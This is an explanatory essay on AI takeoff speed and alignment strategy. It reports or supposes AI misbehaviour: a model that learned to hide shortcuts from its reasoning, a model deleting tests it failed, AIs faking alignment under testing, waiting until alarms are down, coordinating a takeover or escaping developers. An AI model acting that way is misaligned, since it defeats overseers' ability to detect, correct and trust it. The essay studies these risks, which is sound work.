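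That seems optimistic, and he gives no example of a measure that has done it. People usually take the easy measures first, so *s* would tend to fall. Faster research would also reduce *s*. If a rule sets a laboratory back by a year of progress at today's pace, the laboratory could make that up in about five weeks once research is ten times as fast. The people writing the rules would have to speed up just as much.

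### Using up free energy

An AI that escaped from its developers would start with few resources and would need unexploited opportunities, or "free energy", to grow. It might earn money by doing remote work faster than any person, break into poorly secured computers to run more copies of itself, and eventually invent weapons that no army could counter.

Each of these becomes harder for an unaligned AI if aligned systems came first. If aligned systems already do remote work cheaply, the newcomer earns little from it. If they have fixed security flaws in computers, it has fewer to steal. A new weapon also gives it less of an advantage if they have improved the equipment of armies and police forces. Christiano also mentions an ugly fallback in case the security fixes fail, in which an aligned AI quickly takes over any vulnerable machine before an unaligned one can, though few owners would welcome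 this.

One of Christiano's readers doubted that this would be enough. When everything is growing very fast, a system whose power grows slightly faster than the rest of the world's soon becomes vastly stronger, so the reader thought the world would still need something much like a pivotal act. Another reader replied that it is hard to keep outgrowing everyone else, because growth depends on trade, which also enriches the other side.

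Suppose an AI-run business produces 1 unit in an economy of 1,000, and both sides gain equally from every trade. If trade brings each side 1 unit, the business doubles its output while the rest of the economy grows by 0.1%. Once the business makes up half of the economy, equal gains make both sides grow at the same rate, so it can no longer increase its share by trading. The second reader compared this to Tesla, which grew by about 50% a year for ten years while it sold a tiny share of the world's cars, but could not keep growing that fast indefinitely.

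The argument is sound for an AI that grows through trade, but an AI doesn't have to share its gains if it steals computers or does secret research on chips it already controls. That is why computer security is such a large part of the strategy.

Using up free energy would also make a pivotal act harder. An aligned AI that tried to disable the world's chips would face the same repaired computers and well-equipped armies as an unaligned one. Anyone keeping a pivotal act as a last resort would therefore have to attempt it early, before the incremental strategy had made much progress.

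### Software security in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. This is close to what Christiano had in mind, since defenders could look for vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable tool.

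The selected organisations had a head start of only about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get the full hacking ability. Still, many firms take longer than two months to install a patch that has already been written.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was less clear that the model brought a practical gain in finding them. This is discouraging because a defender's work starts with finding flaws, while exploiting them is mainly the attacker's job. Such a restriction may also help for only about seven months, since other developers on the same trend would then catch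 up. Project Glasswing shows that a leading company will sometimes give defenders a head start at some disadvantage to itself, but it provides little evidence of how much safer the world's computers became.

Anthropic's second project covered less software but went further, using Claude to write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof would work. Anthropic, which worked with its partner Theorem, described the results in October 2026 in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. People had rarely written such proofs because the work was so slow; verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

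A proof uses up free energy more thoroughly than an ordinary repair, which removes one flaw that somebody noticed. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, including ones that only a superintelligence would find, though it holds only under its stated conditions. For a library used with RISC-V chips, for example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, faults in the chip, or an employee who gives away a password. There are also millions of open-source packages, and most of the world's private code isn't in any public library.

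The project is still good evidence for one step in Christiano's argument. AI did a large amount of defensive work that people had considered too expensive, and this didn't require anyone to have a decisive lead.

### When attack is easier than defence

Partial repairs can leave an attacker almost as likely to succeed as before, because attackers choose the weakest point. Suppose a company relies on 100 pieces of software, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding a usable hole in each. The chance of finding at least one is 99.4%. If the company halves the risk in every piece, the attacker still succeeds 92% of the time. If it makes 90 of the pieces completely secure, the chance drops to 40%, and if it secures 99, the chance is 5%.

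Most of the benefit therefore comes near the end. This makes a strategy of many partial steps harder to sustain, because the early steps may look useless and companies may stop paying for them. It also suggests that securing some systems completely is worth more than improving all of them slightly, which favours proofs.

An AI could attack more than computers, and a reader who strongly supported Christiano's plan worried that ordinary conflict would not prepare the world for other kinds of attack. Great powers constantly spy on each other, so they learn to protect their secrets. But none of them wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so their defences against one could remain poor even after decades of rivalry. The reader also thought that a more efficient economy might be more fragile, because companies cut costs by relying on a few suppliers and long supply chains.

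Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the most general version of this objection in a 2022 exchange with Christiano. He imagined that, five years after the invention of AGI, people could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones. He thought somebody would still have to immediately use an aligned system for a pivotal act, because equal ability does not protect the defender when attacking is easier than defending.

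Christiano objected to the idea that the world would be relying on luck without such an act. He argued that one could equally say that terrorists just happen not to have found a way to kill everyone. Destruction gets easier over time, but he expects this to happen gradually and people to respond as it happens. They would first build defences against particular threats, such as engineered diseases. States would then restrict particular technologies through laws and treaties. If some technologies were too dangerous for narrow agreements, states would move towards much broader ones and perhaps a strong world government.

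Christiano therefore agrees with Bensinger that the world will eventually need powerful international coordination. But he denies that a laboratory with an AI has to bring it about, and he finds it surprising that MIRI's researchers thought this more likely than gradual political change. Bensinger's objection is strongest if the change Christiano describes as gradual is instead sudden. If a single discovery let any laboratory make a virus that no existing defence could stop, defenders with equally good AI could still lose before they developed a new one. Nobody knows whether such a discovery exists, and slow progress in AI does not rule it out.

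*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how the same advantage could cause a war between people whose AI systems all obey them. In a fairly slow takeoff, a pivotal act would be risky or bloody, so probably nobody performs one, and many governments and companies acquire AGI that follows orders. Each would be safer if all held back, but each also fears that another will secretly improve its AI and strike first. The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where nobody can punish a betrayal in a later round, and concludes that the first to attack probably wins.

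Nuclear weapons created a similar fear, and states reduced it by hiding missiles in submarines that could retaliate after any attack. The essay's conclusion depends on AI removing that kind of protection. If a victim could still retaliate, striking first would be much less attractive. A slow takeoff would give states more time to prepare such a deterrent.

### Subjective time

Christiano answered Bensinger partly by saying that five years is a very long time once AI has transformed the economy. He had developed the idea in *Handling destructive technology* (2016), an essay about whether solving alignment merely delays an inevitable need for global coordination. A sceptic might doubt that a short delay matters, because if people haven't learned to control dangerous technologies by 2045, they seem unlikely to manage it by 2047.

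Christiano thinks this sceptic should count subjective time, which measures how much thinking and acting gets done, rather than calendar time. If AI systems do most of the world's work and do it ten times as fast as people did, two calendar years contain about twenty years of research, negotiation and institutional change.

The pace would probably not be constant. Suppose it starts at the ordinary human rate and doubles every four months. After two years, the world has had about 30 years of subjective time, half of it in the last four months. By this measure, someone who only watched for the first year would miss very little, but several years' worth of events would happen during one extra month at the end.

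Subjective time is useful only if the AI thinks on people's behalf. Christiano says that the AI must represent human interests well enough for "the AI had 100 years to think" to mean something. With unaligned AI, the additional thinking would make matters worse. New weapons also arrive faster, so people get no more thinking time per invention than they had before, and the argument only answers the complaint that they would have much less.

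Some work has to wait for people, which limits how much AI can speed it up. If a task needs *H* years of human time and *A* years of work that AI can do *s* times as fast, it takes *H* + *A*/*s* years. Suppose a treaty normally takes six years, with one year needed by ministers and parliaments and five spent on drafting, technical studies and designing inspections. AI ten times as fast as people would cut the total to a year and a half, but even AI a thousand times as fast would leave it at slightly over a year. Weapons research might involve far less waiting for people, so it would gain more from the same speed-up.

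States could shorten *H* by letting AI negotiate and vote on their behalf, but they would then give up some of the control the treaty was supposed to protect.

### Who does the alignment work

Takeoff speed also affects what a safety researcher outside the large companies should work on. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that he and others had been confusing two very different situations.

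Shlegeris wrote that in a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people already worried about extinction do most of the alignment research. The sensible thing for them is to try to solve the technical problem. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have alignment problems that cost companies money, and industry puts many people to work on them. A worried outsider then has to predict what those people will do anyway and look for what they will miss. Shlegeris described this as a strange collaboration across time with a larger group of researchers who might not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead.

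Shlegeris applied this to a well-known proposal of Christiano's, in which people use the current AI to help supervise the training of the next one. He had thought of it as an invention that safety researchers would need to promote. He came to think that companies would obviously do the simple version, because anyone training a system to answer questions would use the previous system to help check the answers. He therefore saw the proposal as more like a forecast, useful for showing how far the method could go before it broke down.

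Companies have largely done what Shlegeris predicted. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) reports that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's work, that the company uses GPT-4 to help moderate content, and that it has used its reasoning model o1 to improve o1's own alignment. This supports his claim about who would do the routine work. It is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, since companies would want these methods in the early years of a slow or a fast takeoff.

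Readers of Shlegeris's post disagreed about how much the industrial work would help. One imagined a team that trains a self-driving car in simulation and patches each failure as it appears. The team ends up with 1,001 patches, mostly for things like looking at street signs, that would be useless for aligning an AGI. An economy of such systems could make AI look well behaved without solving the important problem. Another reader thought Shlegeris underestimated existing research, because people with no particular fear of extinction already did most of the work that could reasonably be called alignment. Both readers could be describing the same research, since the number of people working on alignment doesn't determine whether their methods would work on a superintelligence.

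A third reader argued that the technical problem needs early work even if takeoff is certain to be slow. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, the research comes too late, however large *N* is. Adding people doesn't always help, and neither does adding AI when the delay comes from people being slow to understand or accept new ideas. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s. Every group with a large enough computer would have to understand and apply the principles of safe AI, so somebody has to start early on writing the textbooks and persuading stubborn people.

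This reply is consistent with the treaty calculation. Outsiders can add the most by starting with work that humans must do a large part of, since the work that AI will soon do quickly can wait.

### Continuity as company policy

Large developers have built the expectation of gradual progress into their safety plans. OpenAI says it used to imagine AGI as a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, the company could only practise for the moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It cites GPT-2, the language model it at first declined to release in full in 2019, as an example.

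OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. "In the continuous world", it writes, people make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It calls its method iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, studying how people use and misuse it, and letting society adapt before the next release. It adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model becomes too dangerous for general release, OpenAI may limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has made and keep the AI private.

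OpenAI seems to have been unsure how to describe its earlier caution. A version of its statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* calls the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The present version calls it "outsized" and says safety lessons come from it. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He feared that the statement would make OpenAI favour releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His accusation has some historical support, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, which looks much like a more cautious form of iterative deployment.

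OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the incremental method worked as intended. The company trained a model to work on long tasks and gave a limited number of its own staff access. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. People could see and survive this failure, so the example does not show whether such lessons carry over to a system that could overpower its developers.

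*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, one researcher's criticism published by MIRI, argues that OpenAI treats "continuous" as if it meant slow, although a smooth trend can lead somewhere terrible. OpenAI predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s, and expects the transformation to begin within a few years. Foreseeing that much change in a short period does not make it manageable.

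The criticism is correct about the word and identifies a gap in OpenAI's argument. Learning from each system takes time, so iterative deployment needs enough time between systems as well as small steps. If OpenAI needed three months to study each release and a better model was ready every month, continuity would help little.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's plan partly on approximate continuity, their term for the assumption that general ability will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They make no assumption about how quickly it will rise in calendar time, and they consider it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop.

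Both can be true. Suppose ability rises by one step whenever research effort doubles. If AI multiplies the effort by 32 in six months, ability rises five steps in that time. This is close to a jump in calendar time, but exactly on trend relative to research effort. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI will have to do the great majority of the thinking that safety requires, so that the effort spent preparing for new abilities grows along with the effort that produces them. This applies Christiano's idea of subjective time in a company's technical plan, and it has the same weakness, because people would have to make important decisions quickly and rely on the AI's advice.

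They also specify which surprises the plan could tolerate:

- **Size.** A model must not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step.
- **Frequency.** Surprises must be rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
- **Breadth.** A surprise should affect one narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit the harm.

The evidence for continuity is reasonable but not fully reassuring. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, who found that scores on broad collections of tests are predictable to within about 20 percentage points when developers use ten times as much computing power. A model that developers expected to score 60% might therefore score 80%, which could be the difference between an assistant and a competent attacker. They also cite Grace and colleagues, who searched the history of technology and found that sudden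 jumps were rare, though several inventions made more than a century of progress at once by at least one measure.

Google DeepMind limits its plan to AI that matches or exceeds the most skilled 1% of adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Continuous progress allows it to leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work. Within that range, the plan is a coherent version of the incremental strategy, and it includes using AI to repair critical infrastructure quickly.

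### Problems that training hides

Developers can learn from the current system only if its problems are visible. The sharpest reply to Shlegeris in 2022 was that companies would train their models in ways that hid these problems. Developers often train models by asking people to rate the answers, and a model can earn a good rating for a wrong answer if the rater doesn't notice the error. On this view, weaker systems in a slow takeoff would have plenty of alignment problems, but the risk of a takeover would never look much more obvious.

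Shlegeris expected the public to notice problems with AI systems. He thought most machine-learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's news feed pursued clicks in a way that made people somewhat unhappy, and that they knew this from using it. The critic answered that companies fix the problems customers complain about, which leaves the ones customers don't notice or don't trace to the product. The critic added that fixing visible problems might even create subtler ones.

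Christiano had accepted part of this. He thinks people can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market will not force them to solve it in time. He disagrees about hidden ability, arguing that if developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, training will weed out any system that pretends to be less capable than it is. That is a good reply to the fear that an AI will secretly become far more powerful than it appears, but it does not apply to hidden misbehaviour, because a model that cheats unnoticed can look more impressive than an honest one.

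Google measured something close to this in 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Details appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) drew attention to the figures.

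If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

Google also compared this run with a later, similar one in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. In the second run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The first run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. It also involved an accidental penalty on private reasoning, while the 2022 critic was talking about companies that respond to customers. But the mechanism is the same, since in both cases training rewards the model for not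 showing a fault.

The finding is also some evidence for Shlegeris, who expected this kind of industrial alignment research. A large company looked for a hidden alignment problem, measured it and told its competitors, and Google cites the finding as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But a developer that follows this policy has to put up with a model that openly discusses cheating, while a less careful rival can make its model look honest within one training run.

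## Whether gradual progress gives repeated chances to correct mistakes

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing whatever went wrong. Gradual progress seems to allow the same for AI, since developers could correct each system's faults before building a slightly stronger one. Yudkowsky argues that this method stops working at the first critical try, the first time an AI that could overpower humanity is running, because nobody will be able to fix that AI if it is unaligned.

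### Two claims about the first critical try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the phrase in terms of power in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead in power to impose its will on everyone else. Until some AI has that advantage, any takeover attempt would fail, whatever the AI's goals. After that, human survival depends on what the AI does. Carlsmith adds that developers won't necessarily know when they have reached this point, and that even if they get past it safely, they may face the same problem again if they build a more powerful AI.

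Having to succeed the first time is not always alarming. If a new bottle of water contained a deadly poison, you couldn't learn from the mistake of drinking it, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. People also get some very difficult things right the first time by rehearsing under safer conditions. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which came two months after the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

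People often conflate two claims about the first critical try: that alignment has to work the first time failure would be fatal, and that nobody can learn how to make it work before then. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts the first claim, rejects the second, and complains that Yudkowsky often fails to distinguish them. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't yet answer, and standards for understanding the inside of an AI that they can't yet meet. Christiano expects them to make progress on all of these by trial and error.

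Christiano thinks that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem far harder for institutions, because the market won't force companies to do this work in time, but not much harder for science. Most of the scientists work for those institutions, though, so the smaller effect on science offers limited reassurance.

In *The Problem*, MIRI comes close to making the second claim. It argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear in AI too weak to be dangerous, so developers will face them with "little time to iterate and no prior experience solving the problem on weaker systems".

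### The dragon analogy

In August 2025, Shlegeris argued in the comments under MIRI's essay that the whole essay implicitly assumed a fast takeoff, because it left out the years in which AI might be about as capable as people. One of the essay's contributors answered that most of its points would also hold in a slow takeoff. Shlegeris gave the sentence about the first critical try as an exception, since a slow takeoff would provide the time and the experience.

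Yudkowsky replied with a story about raising a dragon in your city. You can learn a lot from the dragon while it is small, but one day it will be strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city down. What you learned from the hatchling then has to hold for the adult the first time. It makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. Having a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, all maturing at slightly different rates, doesn't help either, because at some point the dragons together could destroy the city.

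Carlsmith had already described how AIs might be able to take over together even if none could do so alone. He thinks people can and should try to prevent any single AI from being able to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. But the rest of the world will probably rely on other AIs to do this. Companies will need AI to keep out AI hackers, and armies will need AI to fight armies that have it.

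The systems would still have to coordinate, which people could make difficult by denying them any private way to communicate. Carlsmith also describes a takeover with no coordination, in which several AIs seize power separately and people can't contain them all. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may have recovered from the first escape before they have to deal with the second. But people may lose control of both if they escape in the same week, perhaps because a war gave both an opportunity.

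Groups of people already have this kind of collective power. The soldiers of most countries could overthrow their government if they all decided to. They rarely do, partly out of loyalty and partly because a coup is hard to organise in secret. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of our confidence in such groups rests on their motives and how much on other obstacles, and whether those obstacles would also restrain AI. Copies of the same AI could probably predict each other's decisions more easily than soldiers can.

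Shlegeris agreed that no plan can remove all the risk of going from systems that couldn't win to systems that could. But Yudkowsky claimed that the lessons from weaker systems would probably not carry over, and the dragon story doesn't show that. Conditions always differ somewhat between where people test a machine and where they use it, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky therefore has to name something about the more powerful AI that would make the earlier lessons fail.

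The dragon story is persuasive partly because everyone already knows that dragons are fierce. Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, which gives a different impression. He thinks that humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of them kept running the programme, it might not break down until far beyond that range. Shlegeris likewise imagined breeding dragons for intelligence while weeding out any tendency to plot. But no breeder has ever had to select among animals that understood the breeding programme and had a reason to mislead the breeder.

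### An opportunity that an AI can recognise

The AI's understanding of its own situation is the most likely thing to change at the step. Once it can win, it may know that it can, and may behave differently. MIRI compares testing an AI before that point to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. Someone who planned to become a tyrant could easily play nicely during the game.

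Another participant in the 2025 discussion explained the difficulty by comparing cars with satellites. Crash tests are good evidence about a new car because the manufacturer crashes nearly exact copies of the cars it sells. Satellites are harder to test because a vacuum chamber on the ground still has gravity. The participant then imagined a satellite with one program for testing and a quite different one for flight. If its engineers were allowed to run only the test program before launch, they could fix every fault they found and still know very little about how the satellite would behave in orbit.

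It is hard to test how an AI would act on a chance to take over the world if it can tell a real chance from a fake one. Nobody can safely offer it a real chance, and a fake one has to fool a system that may know a lot about how the world should look. Good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence of alignment as AI improves. Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or only pretending, and an aligned AI would pass your test 95% of the time. If a clumsy pretender would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the AI is aligned from 50% to about 83%. If a skilled pretender would also pass 95% of the time, the chance stays at 50%. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if alignment one day seemed to improve suddenly and wonderfully because the AI had worked out what people wanted to see.

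An AI might also act before it was sure of winning. If it had a 10% chance now and expected its developers to replace it soon with an AI that had different goals, waiting could leave it with no chance. A failed attempt would give people a very clear warning, but learning from such attempts would be dangerous. After eight of them, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be 57%. Survivable and fatal failures are therefore less sharply separated than in the dragon story. People can get some real evidence from failed attempts, but they can also lose before an AI is sure of winning.

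Shlegeris accepted much of this. He said it would be foolish to keep giving AIs more power simply because they behaved well when they had none. But he pointed out that this problem arises only if an AI is already working against people. If it isn't, he sees much less reason to expect things to go wrong when it becomes strong enough to win. He would try to make sure that no AI is hostile by then, so that the step isn't especially frightening.

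### When an AI turns hostile and when it could win

Whether anyone gets repeated chances to correct mistakes depends on the gap between the level of ability at which AI built by current methods starts trying to take power from people and the level at which it would succeed. The dragon story is most frightening if the two levels are close together, and Shlegeris sees no strong argument that they are. A human, for example, is clever enough to plot against other people but nowhere near capable of overpowering humanity.

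If AI turns hostile long before it could win, it might try to sabotage an experiment or steal a password while it is still worse than its developers at most things. The developers would have a good chance of catching it, and could then change how they train it and see whether the next version still plots. If they missed a plot, they would lose some data or money. Shlegeris thinks repeated correction like this has a reasonable chance of working.

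The weakness is that researchers would practice only on AIs that plot incompetently. If AIs start plotting at a capability level far below the one at which they could win, the first AI that could win will be very different from the ones researchers learned from. If the two levels are close together, the AIs will be more alike, but researchers will have little time to study them. Correction can also hide hostility without removing it, much as a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts after Google accidentally penalized it.

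Now suppose that AI could win a conflict with people long before it turns hostile. The first critical try would pass safely, possibly without anyone noticing. People could then ask this AI, which would be more capable than them but not working against them, to help align the next generation. Shlegeris admits that such AI might be no use for alignment, despite being better than people at most other things.

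In this second case, developers get help but very little practice. They would have survived because the AI happened not to be hostile, without having confirmed that it was safe. With no earlier hostility to study, they would not know whether their methods could prevent it. A later, stronger AI that did turn hostile would already have the power to win.

Takeoff speed determines how much time passes between the two levels. If the levels are five doublings of ability apart, researchers have five years to work in when ability doubles every year, five months when it doubles every month, and five weeks when it doubles every week. A fast takeoff can therefore leave too little time to correct mistakes, even if the gap in ability is large.

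Yudkowsky's argument about concealment leads to a more serious objection. If an AI has no reason to plot until plotting is likely to succeed, it will start plotting only once it is capable enough to succeed, no matter how slowly AI improves. One reader of the discussion similarly argued that today's systems probably have the wrong values already and that plotting is only a symptom of this.

The objection shows that AI systems won't necessarily become visibly hostile at some stage of a slow takeoff. But like the argument about concealment, it assumes that early systems judge their chances well, and nobody knows how often they would reveal their hostility by mistake. Shlegeris was offering only limited reassurance, since he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

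### Twenty-four changes

Yudkowsky answered Shlegeris with a numerical example. Suppose 24 things change between the AI systems whose failures people can survive and the systems whose failures they can't. Researchers notice early signs of 12 of these changes in weaker AI, foresee another six and create them in the laboratory, and miss the last six.

They find and test solutions for all 18 problems they know about. The six changes that nobody foresaw arrive with the dangerous AI, and only two thirds of the solutions still work, so with one solution for each problem, 12 work and six fail. In Yudkowsky's story, everyone then dies. He thought even this was too optimistic, because the society in the story looks hard for every problem and waits until it has tested a solution.

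Shlegeris didn't see why two dozen things should change, since machine learning doesn't normally have many large discontinuities. Another participant asked what might change, suggesting that researchers might lose the ability to catch an AI faking good behaviour, or that AIs meant to oversee others might gain a reason to join them. Yudkowsky agreed and added several more changes. AI might become smarter than any person and then smarter than all of humanity, one generation of AI might write the next, and a system might get access to things it couldn't reach during training.

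These changes are plausible, but the same participant noted that most of them should come one at a time in a gradual takeoff. For example, AI could outthink every individual scientist for years before it could outthink all scientists together. Yudkowsky doubted that only one thing would break at a time, with every earlier problem already fixed. The strongest case for several changes happening at once is an AI uprising that other AIs join. If one system's attempt makes the others more likely to succeed, many could turn hostile in a single day.

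In the dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a character named Simplicia wonders whether this kind of 24-step argument commits an error that Yudkowsky himself has criticised. The error is to make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many steps that must all succeed, then giving each a modest-looking probability. If 24 independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 29%. For an overall chance of 90%, each step would need a 99.6% chance, which sounds wildly overconfident.

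Simplicia draws a comparison with programs that generate pictures, which have to learn what hands and birds look like and which colours and arrangements people enjoy. These programs exist because the requirements aren't independent, and one training method meets most of them. A sceptic could have listed dozens of such requirements and wrongly concluded that no program would ever meet them all.

The same could be true of alignment. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training has made an AI care about what its developers want, in which case all 24 solutions work. In the other 10% of cases, the AI has only learned to please them, and each solution works half the time. Any one solution then has a 95% chance of working, as in the sceptic's calculation, but the chance that all 24 work is about 90%, not 29%.

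One reader of the dialogue correctly pointed out that multiplying probabilities is fine as long as each one takes into account that the earlier steps succeeded. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, because he doesn't multiply probabilities in his illustration. He says that a third of the solutions fail and treats that as enough to kill everyone. Whether that many failures would be enough depends on how the solutions work together.

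### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose six safeguards each have an independent two-thirds chance of working against a dangerous AI. Humanity's chance of survival is (2/3)^6, or about 9%, if all six must work, but 1 − (1/3)^6, or about 99.9%, if any one of them is enough. The two sides can therefore agree on how reliable each safeguard is and still disagree about whether humanity is likely to survive.

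Yudkowsky assumes something close to the first case, because each of his solutions deals with a different problem. A reader who objected to his example was thinking of the second case. If several monitors watch an AI for signs of malice and any one of them can trigger a shutdown, a malicious AI has to evade them all. The reader thought that if developers built in enough overlap, two thirds of their solutions working should be plenty.

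Real safeguards are a mixture of the two cases. An airliner can fly on one of its two engines, but it needs both wings, and if it runs out of fuel, both engines stop. AI safeguards will also be mixed. Two alarms in the same data centre may back each other up, but neither helps if the AI has already copied itself to someone else's computers. A single cause could also defeat several safeguards at once, as running out of fuel stops both engines.

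The table below gives the chance of survival with six safeguards. Each safeguard has a two-thirds chance of working in every column, and the columns differ only in how correlated the failures are. In the middle column, there is a 20% chance of a common cause that defeats all six, and otherwise they fail independently.

| What survival requires | Independent failures | 20% chance of a common cause | All work or all fail |
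|---|---|---|---|
| All six safeguards work | 9% | 27% | 67% |
| At least four work | 68% | 75% | 67% |
| Any one works | 99.9% | 80% | 67% |

If failures share a common cause, they cluster together, which leaves more occasions when nothing fails. This improves the odds in Yudkowsky's case but worsens them far more in his critic's, where the chance of disaster rises from about one in 730 to one in five even though no individual safeguard has become less reliable.

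*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail. The three methods that are easiest to add to present training were all vulnerable to the same five conditions, including early deception by the AI and very large or sudden gains in ability. Six of the seven methods were vulnerable to the AI applying the wrong lesson from its alignment training in new situations. Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning about how the methods work, not on experiments, and they describe the analysis as highly exploratory.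 But it suggests that developers who combine the easiest methods may have much less protection than the number of methods implies.

Their analysis also shows why slower progress would help with some common causes and not others. Two of those three methods can use one AI to train or judge another, so they might fail if the second were far more capable than the first. Smaller steps between generations would reduce that risk. The third relies on people to judge what the AI produces, so it will stop working once AI is far enough beyond human understanding, even if that takes 30 years.

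A backup can fail from the same cause as the part it backs up, as happened on the space shuttle Challenger. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a discussion of objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, includes an exchange about whether AI safety can improve steadily, as car safety has. One participant thought that good enough alignment would suffice. Another brought up Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because the seal on a joint in one of its boosters failed. The joint had two rubber rings, the second in case the first failed, but cold weather had stiffened both.

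Even independent safeguards protect people much less well against an AI that can wait for them to fail than against accidents. Suppose an AI has six alarms around it, each out of order on one day in three, at random. All six will be out on about one day in 729. An accident would go unnoticed only if it happened on one of those days, which is very unlikely. An AI that could tell which alarms were working could wait for such a day, which would take two years on average.

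### What a slower takeoff buys

The clearest benefit of a slow takeoff is that fewer things change at once. If Yudkowsky's 24 changes were spread evenly over six years, one would arrive every three months. A laboratory that needed a month to understand and fix each problem would finish about two months before the next one arrived. If the changes were spread over six months, nearly one would arrive every week, and the same laboratory would have fixed only about six by the end, with about 18 left.

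Slower progress also gives outsiders more time to see how good developers are at handling problems. A reader of *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* distinguished fixing problems from preventing them, and only prevention helps at the first critical try. If a team has noticed and fixed three problems, its record should make us less confident that it will prevent the fourth. If it has prevented every problem so far, we can be somewhat more hopeful.

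By that standard, the record so far is poor. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris replied that this was a bad example of a surprise, since many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted such cheating for years. He is right, but developers still failed to prevent a problem they had been expecting. Shlegeris also thought the cheating had declined as training methods improved, but a later commenter thought GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated much more than their predecessors and were better at it.

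Shlegeris was describing what careful developers could do in a gradual takeoff. If they worked on stopping AI from cheating until their methods succeeded, and those methods kept working until AI could nearly replace AI researchers, he thought the methods would probably hold for another tenfold increase in effective computing power. He expected real companies to be far more reckless. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is what people do discover in weaker systems, not what they could have discovered. Both are right, because slow progress makes learning possible but doesn't ensure that anyone will learn enough.

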